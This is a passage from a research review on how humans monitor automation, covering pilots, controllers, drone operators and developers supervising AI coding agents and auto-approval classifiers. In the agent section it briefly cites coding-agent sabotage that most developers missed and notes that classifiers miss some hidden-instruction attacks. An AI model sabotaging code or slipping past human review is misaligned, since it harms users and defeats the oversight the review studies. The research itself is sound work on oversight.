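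The share of answers describing thoughts unrelated to the task rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Participants' pupils were smaller when their minds wandered, and they rated the work as less demanding. The researchers analyzed pupil size only while participants were looking at the main screen, so some participants were looking at the autopilot while thinking about other things. Counting their dwell time as monitoring would overstate their attention to it.

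Unreliable alerts drew pilots' eyes to the gauges in the drone simulation by Wickens and colleagues, but Gouraud and colleagues found no sign that unreliability also keeps people's minds on the task. Their participants trusted the autopilot less on the day it made more mistakes, but their minds wandered about as often. The participants had only one thing to watch, with an obstacle about every 45 seconds, which left plenty of time to think about something else.

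During such quiet work, an operator may become less alert over an hour or more, which is a loss of vigilance. An operator who is still alert may also withdraw from the task because it hasn't required anything of them for a while, which is disengagement. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, separated the two by varying how long participants waited between decisions during a session of about 90 minutes.

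Twelve people monitored an autopilot and judged whether each significant change it made was correct. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. The researchers analyzed eye movements in the four seconds before each change, when nothing important was happening on the screen and participants chose for themselves where to look.

Ficarella and colleagues found that people responded more slowly when they had waited longer for a change. People also looked around the screen less after longer waits and later in the session, so a supervisor can't tell from reduced scanning alone whether an operator is affected by a long wait or by time on the task. The researchers could distinguish the two with other measures, including blinks and how wide the eyes were open. They could also predict reaction times from eye movements better than chance. The study had only 12 participants, so the patterns need to be replicated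 before anyone uses them to monitor pilots. The researchers also excluded trials without a response, so the slower reactions don't show whether people missed more changes after a long wait.

A police pilot who has lost vigilance near the end of a shift may need a break, while one who has disengaged after a minute of uneventful flight may only need something to do.

### When workload raises or lowers monitoring

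Operators monitor automation less under load when the extra work is a manual task that needs their eyes continuously. In the tracking experiments, this happened even though participants knew the automation was unreliable. In the 2018 results, participants looked at the automation less under load even though they also trusted it less, which is especially hard to reconcile with a general shift towards relying on automation.

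Operators can maintain or increase their monitoring when the automation gives them a specific reason to look. Busy pilots looked at the gauges about four seconds after a dependable alert. When alerts were known to miss failures, pilots spent more time looking at the gauges even before anything had gone wrong. The double-checking in Ruff's 2002 experiment seems to be the same response to doubt about the automation.

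The strength of that response is less certain when the operator is busy. Wickens and colleagues measured dwell time on the gauges only in the less busy periods, so their experiment can't show whether miss-prone alerts still made pilots look at the gauges more once the camera task became demanding. The fall in detected failures from 100% to 58% suggests that any extra checking was not enough.

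## Surveys and observations of operators at work

*Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, which Olson and Sarter first presented in 1998. The pilots compared management by consent, in which the automation asks before it acts, with management by exception and full automation. They strongly preferred consent, and the reason they gave most often was control.

The pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task wasn't critical. This supports the idea that busy operators turn towards automation, but only in the sense of engaging it. Their stated preferences don't show what they do in the cockpit or where they look. They also knew automation could go wrong, since 78% had been surprised by it at some point.

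Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether asking pilots for approval protects them when they are short of time. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control clearances (instructions such as a new route or altitude). Every descent contained a conflict, in which either the clearance included incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately.

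The pilots could have stopped the automation, but they often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the action go ahead. They did worst when the automation carried out the clearance incorrectly, and were most likely to miss the error when the automation did more than they expected.

Pilots under time pressure complied with the automation by approving proposals they hadn't understood, so their approval added little safety. The surveyed pilots favored management by exception in such conditions, meaning that the automation acts unless the pilot vetoes the action. This would not have solved the problem, because a pilot who doesn't notice a conflict won't veto the action either.

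### Why pilots miss what the automation is doing

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review for the US Air Force, explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft look at particular indications to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect, instead of regularly scanning all their instruments, as they used to. This saves time, but it works badly when the automation does something they didn't expect as well.

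When a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude restrictions for the descent, because those may not suit the new approach. If air traffic control has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, controllers still expect the pilot to meet the old restrictions. The pilot often misses the deletion because he or she has no reason to check for it. In the terms of the SEEV model, the pilot's expectancy of a change to the restrictions is close to zero.

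Operators sometimes miss an error even when they look in the right place. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study in which one system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically. This is probably an earlier report of the experiment with the 757 pilots. Pilots with this system knew less about the current state of the aircraft. They were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them, and when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some tried to diagnose a faulty autopilot.

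Cockpit automation tends to reduce workload during the cruise, when pilots already have little to do, and increase it during departure and arrival, when they have to keep entering new routes and altitudes. The 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, happened during such an arrival. The crew had accepted an unexpected straight-in approach, which left them short of time. They entered "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo, but in the flight computer this selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned off course. The crew took almost a minute to realize this, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Under time pressure, they had handed navigation to the automation but were slow to check what it was doing.

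### Controllers watching real errors

Air traffic controllers also supervise vehicles that they don't steer. In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, a study for the FAA, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) had 20 experienced controllers in Atlanta watch re-creations of 14 real errors in which a controller had let aircraft come closer together than the rules allowed.

The re-creations combined recorded radar data with the radio conversations and covered the ten minutes before the error. The researchers stopped each one two minutes before the error and again when it happened. They blanked the screen and gave the controllers a map with no aircraft on it. The controllers marked every aircraft they knew about and gave details such as altitude, speed and heading.

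On average, the controllers reported 67% of the aircraft present. The share fell quickly once there were more than about eight to ten aircraft, and the controllers also knew less about the aircraft they did report. The number of aircraft accounted for about 33% of the variation in the share reported, while the controllers' own workload ratings accounted for only 6%.

When traffic was heavy, however, the controllers were no worse at identifying pairs of aircraft that were too close together or soon would be. They correctly identified 86% of these pairs but recognized only 23% of the aircraft that were still carrying out an instruction. Endsley and Rodgers conclude that busy controllers paid less attention to some aircraft and details so they could keep track of the most important ones.

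The follow-up that controllers neglected resembles monitoring automation, because a controller gives an instruction and then has to check that the aircraft carries it out. A police pilot who sends Drone 2 to an accident has to do the same. The controllers' results suggest that this checking is among the first tasks people drop when workload is high, even if they protect the main safety task.

The method measures what controllers could remember, which may differ from what they looked at. Suppose a controller looks at every aircraft but can place only eight on a blank map. That controller would score 100% with eight aircraft and 50% with 16, despite attending to all of them. Endsley and Rodgers cite earlier work in which answers to such questions reflected how people divided their attention, but an eye tracker would have measured this more directly.

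Memory limits don't fully explain the missed errors, because an imminent loss of separation is what a controller should be least likely to forget. Four controllers watched each re-creation. In eight of the 14 re-creations, at least one of them failed to identify the error as it happened, and in five of those eight they had also failed to report at least one of the aircraft involved. The controllers who made the original errors had also been unaware of them in eight of the 12 cases where this was known. Individual carelessness is a less likely explanation because other trained people had similar lapses.

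### Watching compared with controlling

The Atlanta controllers were only watching, which may have reduced their awareness. Endsley and Rodgers compare them with trainees in a 1991 study who were controlling simulated traffic.

| Correct answers about | Experienced controllers, watching | Trainees, controlling |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 60% | 73% |
| Heading | 48% | 82% |
| Speed | 28% | 53% |

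The trainees did much better despite having less experience. The two studies used different traffic and slightly different methods, so the table can't show how much of the gap came from passive watching. The comparison still matters for automation, because controllers would mostly watch if software separated the aircraft. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods describe proposals of this kind, in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and the controller would manage the exceptions.

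Incident reports suggest that competing tasks are the main reason people miss information. Endsley and Rodgers summarize a 1996 analysis of 33 incidents involving controllers, drawn from a voluntary reporting system. In 17 of them, somebody failed to monitor or observe available information. Nine of those 17 involved distraction by another task, three high workload and two poor vigilance. People choose which incidents to report, so these proportions may not hold for all errors.

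Such records are less useful for working out whether high workload makes errors more likely. Several older studies found more controller errors under low and moderate workload than under high workload, but this may be because controllers spend more of their time in quieter conditions. If controllers made nine errors in 90 quiet hours and three in ten busy hours, most of the errors would have happened in quiet hours, but the rate would be three times as high in busy ones. To calculate the rates, researchers need to know how many hours controllers worked at each level of workload, which error reports don't include.

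The workload figures in those reports are also weak. Investigators with little or no training in the task estimated the controller's workload after the error, on a poorly defined five-point scale. Knowing about the error could have influenced their estimates. The controllers watching the re-creations rated workload higher at the moment of the error than two minutes earlier, although the number of aircraft had not risen. Endsley and Rodgers acknowledge that the error may have raised the ratings, rather than high workload having caused the error.

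### Delivery pilots with 30 and 76 drones

There is less evidence about working drone pilots, partly because a US company needs an exception from section 107.35 of the aviation regulations before one of its pilots can fly more than one drone at a time.

In *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements*, Adams, Uriarte and colleagues (2022) reviewed about 100 papers to help the FAA decide whether and how to change the rule. They found no field studies of the kinds of missions that companies plan to fly. Participants in the studies they reviewed generally had neither a drone pilot's certificate nor other flying experience, and very few studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions or lost aircraft.

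Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested six pilots employed by Wing, a drone delivery company, in conditions closer to real work. The pilots used Wing's own interface and simulator. They had much the same duties as on a normal shift, but with more drones over a larger area.

Wing's drones receive orders, deliver them and return without help. The pilot watches for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and pauses new departures if necessary. Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions, with about 29 drones in the air on average in the first and 76 in the second. During each session, a crewed aircraft came near the drones, then two more did, and finally the weather became unsuitable for flying.

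The researchers used heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted 60 or more as overload. The average was about 29 in both sessions, and no pilot came close to 60.

This was far below their own forecast. They had assumed that the workload of monitoring *n* drones would be:

w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

Here *a* is the workload of monitoring one drone. The formula uses a logarithm (ln) because people can scan a group efficiently, so each extra drone adds less work than the one before. Going from 29 drones to 76 raises *w* by about 18%. If workload grew in proportion to the number of drones, it would rise by about 160%. After adding the work of handling aircraft, weather and the researchers' questions, the model predicted average workloads of 78 and 92, both in the overload range. Adams and colleagues attribute the error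 to limitations of the modeling software and a lack of accurate models for this kind of work.

The pilots also wore eye trackers, which recorded how they divided their looking time.

| Share of recorded looking time | About 29 drones | About 76 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Map of crewed aircraft | 54% | 60% |
| Wing's display of its drones | 21% | 18% |
| Weather report | 3% | 4% |
| Chat window and everything else | 22% | 18% |

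In the second session, pilots had more than two and a half times as many drones as in the first, but spent a slightly smaller share of their time looking at the drones' display. They looked at it for roughly 0.4 seconds per drone per minute in the first session and 0.14 seconds in the second, too little in either case to follow each flight. They relied on the drones to manage themselves while they looked for outside hazards. The pilots weren't overloaded, so high workload isn't needed to explain this. Their instructions were to decide whether to pause mainly from the map of crewed aircraft.

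Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they write that they "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance. Every pilot had the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice, and many said they had been unsure what to expect in their first session. The pilots' ratings of their own workload fell from the first session to the second, but practice could have hidden an increase in workload caused by the extra drones. With only six pilots, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

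Low workload didn't guarantee that pilots noticed changes, either. The new weather report required them to pause departures. In the first session, four of the six had not done so about two minutes after the report changed, and three still had not after more than five minutes. In the second session, only one pilot was this late. Adams and colleagues say the briefings before the sessions influenced these results, but the pilots also had little reason to look at a display that rarely changed.

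The pilots nevertheless answered at least 92% of the situation awareness questions correctly in every condition. Two out of three questions asked whether the pilot expected the system's status or operability to change in the next few minutes, and these were easy to get right because the correct answer was nearly always no. A high average could therefore hide a failure at the one point in the hour when the pilot had to act.

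### A swarm of about 100 robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker reported in 2023 that one person supervised a swarm of about 100 air and ground robots at an urban training site during field trials for OFFSET, a US military research program. The person's estimated workload repeatedly passed the overload threshold, but they still completed the missions.

The contrast with Wing suggests that the number of vehicles matters less than the decisions they require. Each Wing drone's delivery didn't depend on the others, and the pilots had little to decide except whether to pause departures. But the swarm's commander had to direct a group of robots towards a shared military goal. A fan-out figure from one of these jobs would therefore be of little use for estimating fan-out in the other.

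That explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it, because the OFFSET trials used real robots outdoors, while Wing's pilots worked indoors with simulated drones that rarely needed help. The people, equipment and missions also differed. To isolate the effect of the decisions, researchers would have to give the same operators the same vehicles and change only how much direction the vehicles needed.

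Passing the threshold also doesn't show what the commander stopped monitoring. An overloaded person can still look at the right robot, and three Wing pilots failed to act on the weather even though their workload was normal.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Cummings and colleagues attribute the Patriot shootdowns of a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 to automation bias. The shootdowns killed the Tornado's two crew members in March 2003 and the F/A-18's pilot that April. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* wrongly dates both to 2004.

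The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The system sent an electronic identification request and received no reply. The crew then fired in self-defense.

The inquiry identified several contributing factors. The criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and the crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which limited its information about the wider airspace. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

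On this account, the crew complied with a wrong classification. They didn't simply let a veto period run out while attending to something else, as can happen under management by exception. The inquiry's findings concern the Tornado and don't establish what happened with the F/A-18.

Cummings and colleagues infer that automation bias explains the operators' behavior. They base this on laboratory evidence that people often approve recommendations from unreliable systems, and argue that operators under the added stress of combat would be at least as likely to do so.

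The crew may have accepted the classification without enough thought, or they may have checked what they could and found nothing to contradict it, since the symbol on the screen and the missing reply both suggested a missile. If they had hesitated and the threat had been real, they could have been killed. Better attention would have helped only if the crew had access to information showing that the classification was wrong.

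Investigators can reconstruct the events that led to a launch, but they can't rerun them with working identification equipment or a less hurried crew. An inquiry also begins with a failure, and Patriot crews may have correctly rejected other false classifications during the war. Without knowing how many, nobody can calculate how often crews accepted bad advice or whether they did so more often when busy.

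## Studies of people supervising AI software agents

An AI software agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing code, running commands or searching websites. A company that makes these agents can count every action its users approve or refuse, including those that never lead to an accident. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) suggests that people overseeing agents mainly have to allocate attention, rather than give commands as they do with conventional software.

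A developer can supervise a coding agent in much the same ways as a pilot supervises drones. One way is to approve each step, which is management by consent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every command and file change, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The other way is to let the agent run and interrupt it if something looks wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on its individual and team plans. In this mode, separate software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. This resembles management by exception, but the blocking is done by software rather than the person, who may never see the action.

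A software agent's work is harder to monitor than a drone's, because a drone that leaves its route appears in the wrong place on the map, while a program that leaves refunds out of a bill may run without any error message. Automated tests can alert the operator, but only to faults that somebody thought to test for. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

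Coding agents also write far faster than people can read. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about five. Reading everything an agent writes in one minute therefore takes about seven and a half minutes. Using one minute as the neglect time and seven and a half as the interaction time, fan-out is 1/7.5 + 1 = 1.13, so a developer who read everything could hardly supervise a second agent. A developer with three agents would have half a minute to review each minute of writing, enough to read about a fifteenth of it. In practice, developers can supervise more agents than this, because agents also spend time waiting for tests to run and nobody needs to read every line.

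### What developers do when there is too much to read

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers, 12 used agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Participants did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, then worked out a plan with it and split the task into pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it ran. They reviewed the result afterwards, and they talked about this kind of oversight most. If they asked for a correction, they often felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else.

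Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers could skip live monitoring because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Agents may now be working on longer tasks. Anthropic's records show that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 during the roughly three months ending in January 2026.

When there was too much to review, the developers used four shortcuts:

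| Shortcut | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests leave out an important case |
| Skim the output for anything odd | The error looks normal |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | The agent is wrong and the developer can't tell |

One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit" to them. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more work than anyone could check completely. Developers also adjusted their checking to the stakes. One approved every line of code that other teams depended on, while another let the agent make changes freely on a prototype. These accounts rely on memory, so they can't show how many errors the shortcuts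 let through.

People running several agents must also work out which one needs attention. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly did this, and eight said they usually ran three at once. They often started another agent to fill the time while they waited for the first. Ten arranged their screens so that they could see every agent at a glance, but developers still missed updates when they looked away. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, and some returned to an agent to find it had been waiting for an answer. The drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment also left vehicles waiting because they hadn't noticed a problem.

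### Wrong answers that look reasonable

Agents that do office work make similar errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people ran three tasks at once with an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed the estimate.

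The researchers later tested a display that listed the requirements of a task, whether the agent had met them, and what it had assumed. Another 12 people judged finished answers with this display and with the original one. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old, and the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. Some explained that the agent's steps or assumptions had made sense. In this small sample, there was no sign that the extra information helped people find more errors, although they found them somewhat faster.

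### An experiment with hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) examined how people check an agent's work. The 36 participants knew at least basic Python. In each of six tasks, they asked a coding agent to write one function. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks because of a defect in two, and had a defect that the checks didn't catch in the other two.

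Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass the supplied checks before they could hand it in, but the researchers had told them these covered only basic functionality. The researchers recorded what participants typed and ran, and tracked their eyes with smart glasses. After each task, participants rated their confidence and how thoroughly they had checked the work.

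Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they handed in faulty code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Success varied far more than confidence, from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks.

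| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Produced evidence, recognized the defect and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

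In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing with a canceled charge revealed the error. A participant who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have seen a balance of $50 instead of zero.

Participants did more than the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks (92%), but they never ran a check that would have revealed most of the defects they missed. Counting tests and inspections would therefore overstate how well they monitored the agent. Similarly, a drone pilot who keeps looking at the battery display won't learn from it that the drone is off course.

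Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect in 35 of the 71 tasks, so their conclusion overstates when it says participants "never" did. Participants produced this evidence in only nine of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, so missing evidence explains most of the failures but not all.

Participants had some idea of how much they had checked, but they were poor at judging whether it was enough. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent longer on tasks they succeeded at, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, but part of that time went on fixing the defect.

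Eye movements didn't reliably distinguish successful attempts to fix a defect from failed ones. Overall, participants who fixed the defect made fewer fixations per minute than those who missed it, but participants who fixed one defect and missed another made more fixations in the task where they succeeded. The researchers analyzed how often and how far the eyes moved, so their analysis doesn't show whether anyone read the faulty line.

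After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. Their success with hidden defects then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were more often relevant, and participants interpreted the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. Some said the first results had made them suspect a trap, so the improvement may reflect a higher expectation of errors as well as practice.

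A visible failure may raise that expectation only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people. The pooled simulator studies by Wickens and colleagues also found that pilots missed fewer unexpected events outside the window after an earlier surprise.

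Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. The participants had no competing job and could work until they were satisfied, so the experiment did not measure how much worse they would do when busy.

### How often users approve and interrupt

Usage records from real work show people's decisions, such as whether to engage automation, but not where their attention goes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

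Interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns for people with about ten sessions to around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruption rate could rise even if people watched less, because users on automatic approval have to interrupt the agent to make corrections they could otherwise make by refusing an action. Some interruptions also need little monitoring, such as the 17% in a large sample that occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

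Neither trend shows what people do when they are busy. Comparing tasks by complexity gives slightly more relevant evidence. In software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each step less practical. They may also come from more experienced users, so the difference isn't necessarily a response to workload.

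Approval rates are also easy to misread. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. The company blames "approval fatigue", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But if 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would have approved just as many. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they gave plans more thought, though they can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

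Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence, because everyone received a request they should have refused. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline suggests that people examine requests less closely after a long series of harmless ones. Approving a harmful command is a failure of compliance.

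Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had seen 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they couldn't lose their own code, so developers at work might refuse more often.

The software behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It missed six that the testers had refused, and another 110 would have got past both the software and the testers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he points to the 11% that the software missed, and wants more independent confirmation of the software's defenses against attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads.

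Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which collects customer stories for Anthropic, describes one engineer who runs three or four agents in auto mode but returns to manual approval for work that affects other teams. Another does so for changes to live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions contain the riskiest work and would show more harm even if manual approval worked just as well as auto mode.

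### More agents without more checking

Long and colleagues tested whether a planning tool and dashboard could help people run several agents. Sixteen developers had 20 minutes to complete six small coding jobs with the tools and 20 minutes for six similar jobs without them. On average, they completed 5.7 jobs with the tools and 4.2 without, and ran up to 3.3 agents at once with the tools and 2.3 without.

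The developers chose how many agents to run, so the experiment can't show how adding an agent affects oversight. It also didn't require them to review the code. They could keep more agents busy, but they didn't report significantly more control or more success in redirecting agents. The result resembles a fan-out figure that counts vehicles in motion but doesn't measure whether the operator would notice one going wrong.

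### Does the design of agents push people out of the loop?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that current agents weaken the human oversight they depend on. Users have to do their own work, follow large amounts of text and judge each request for approval, so they start to approve by habit. Over time, they also lose the skills needed to catch mistakes. The argument extends Bainbridge's account of industrial automation to AI agents.

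The evidence supports the argument's claim about habit. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, and the developers in the interviews relied on shortcuts. However, Passi co-wrote both the interview study and the argument, which cites the study, so the two are not independent.

The claim about lost skills is less certain. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, better programmers fixed more hidden defects, so a loss of skill would matter. But participants who often used agents did no worse than the others, and the researchers didn't follow anyone over time. One person in the preliminary interviews said their coding skills were "getting rusty", which is a reason to investigate but only weak evidence of a loss.

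Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn of a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approval to train and evaluate agents, so if tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could produce agents that make careless approval even more likely. Neither the experiments nor the usage records test this.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can increase unjustified trust, and the display that raised confidence in wrong answers is an example. Anthropic's data are a harder challenge to their argument, because testers who had to approve every command stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the software did. Removing people from those decisions may be an improvement, particularly if they spend the time they save on checking plans and results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi themselves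 suggest reserving approval for decisions that need human judgment. None of these studies has shown that users of automatic approval put the saved attention into better checks.

### Which vehicle findings apply to software agents

Studies of software agents have now produced direct counterparts to some findings from drones and aircraft. They haven't tested the others, so applying those to software agents is still reasoning by analogy.

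| Finding with vehicles | Evidence with software agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People approve automated actions that they should stop | Testers approved 86% of dangerous commands | Reproduced |
| People look at evidence of an error and miss it | Participants misread such evidence in 5 of 35 tasks | Reproduced |
| People miss more failures after a period of reliable automation | Refusals fell from about 17% to 5% | Probably reproduced, if the timing was random |
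| An earlier surprise makes people more alert | 12 of 24 defects fixed right after a failure, 1 of 11 after a delay | Suggestive, from very few people |
| Operators prefer to hand over less critical work | Developers describe doing this | Reproduced in self-reports |
| Unnoticed waits limit how many vehicles one person can supervise | Developers describe finding agents stuck | Analogy, with no measured waits |
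| A harder competing task reduces monitoring | Some people say they check less when rushed | Analogy |
| False alarms and missed faults affect reliance and compliance differently | No comparison of the two | Analogy |

The effect of a competing task matters most for a busy operator, and testing it with software agents would take a different kind of experiment. Researchers would have to assign people one, three or five agents, plant defects in the agents' work, and record which checks could have exposed the defects. They would also have to vary people's other work separately, because adding agents increases both the workload and the amount of automation to monitor.

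## Experiments on ways to support the operator's attention

Designers have tried to help busy operators by letting automation take on more work at difficult moments, recommending which vehicle to look at next, and adding alerts and explanations. These aids may lead operators to monitor the automation more, or free their attention for other tasks. They may also only make the job feel easier, changing operators' ratings without changing what they notice.

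Adaptive automation changes how much it does during a mission in response to a trigger. For example, the police pilot's software could take over checking the camera images when a third call comes in, after the pilot misses two warnings, or when the pilot's brain or heart signals suggest overload. The number of calls doesn't measure how well the pilot is coping, and waiting for missed warnings means the software acts only after something has gone wrong. Brain and heart signals might give earlier notice, but they are harder to interpret. The simplest option is to let the pilot turn on the extra help with a button.

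### Help triggered by poor performance

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had 16 people supervise a simulated aircraft and a ground vehicle. Participants identified targets in the aircraft's images, decided what the ground vehicle should do when it stopped, and responded to radio messages. A symbol on the map also moved eight times in each five-minute mission, and participants pressed a key if they noticed.

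In some missions, participants did all of this by hand. In others, software took over target identification halfway through. In the adaptive missions, the software took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes so far.

| | By hand | Software always took over | Software took over if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
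| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

With the software's help, participants noticed about twice as many map changes and responded correctly to more radio messages. Automating one task had freed attention for the others. The experiment doesn't show whether people monitored the automation more, because the researchers didn't measure how often participants checked the targets the software identified.

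The 16 participants in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues each completed four adaptive missions, in which the software took over only when a person needed help. It took over in 60 of those 64 missions, and in those 60 it did the same thing as in the missions where it always took over. Participants still noticed more changes in the adaptive missions, by 15 percentage points. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this to help that arrives only when it is needed, but even if participants had noticed every change in the four missions without a takeover, that would explain less than four of the 15 points. The difference was statistically significant, but its cause is unclear.

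US Air Force researchers tested a performance trigger on the simulator they had used to study matched and mixed levels of automation. According to Ruff and Calhoun, the software changed the level of automation for the image task depending on how well people did on five types of task. Participants did better on the image task and on other tasks than they did with a fixed level. However, the software raised the level more often than it lowered it. More automation improved performance, so people rarely did badly or well enough on their own for the software to return work to them. An operator who needed help for two busy minutes could therefore continue to receive it for much longer and become complacent. When the researchers made it easier for the level to fall, people still worked faster and more accurately on the images than with a fixed level.

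The benefit might come from the change in automation level itself, which could keep people alert whatever triggers it. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) compared a group whose automation level changed according to their performance with a group whose level changed as time passed. The groups performed about equally well. However, with only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for the performance trigger, and that group's level also changed more often. None of these experiments has shown that the timing of the help matters.

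### Brain signals compared with a button

*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, describes two NASA-funded experiments, with data analyzed from 36 people in each. Participants did much the same tracking, fuel and monitoring tasks as in the complacency experiments, but only the tracking task could switch between manual and automatic.

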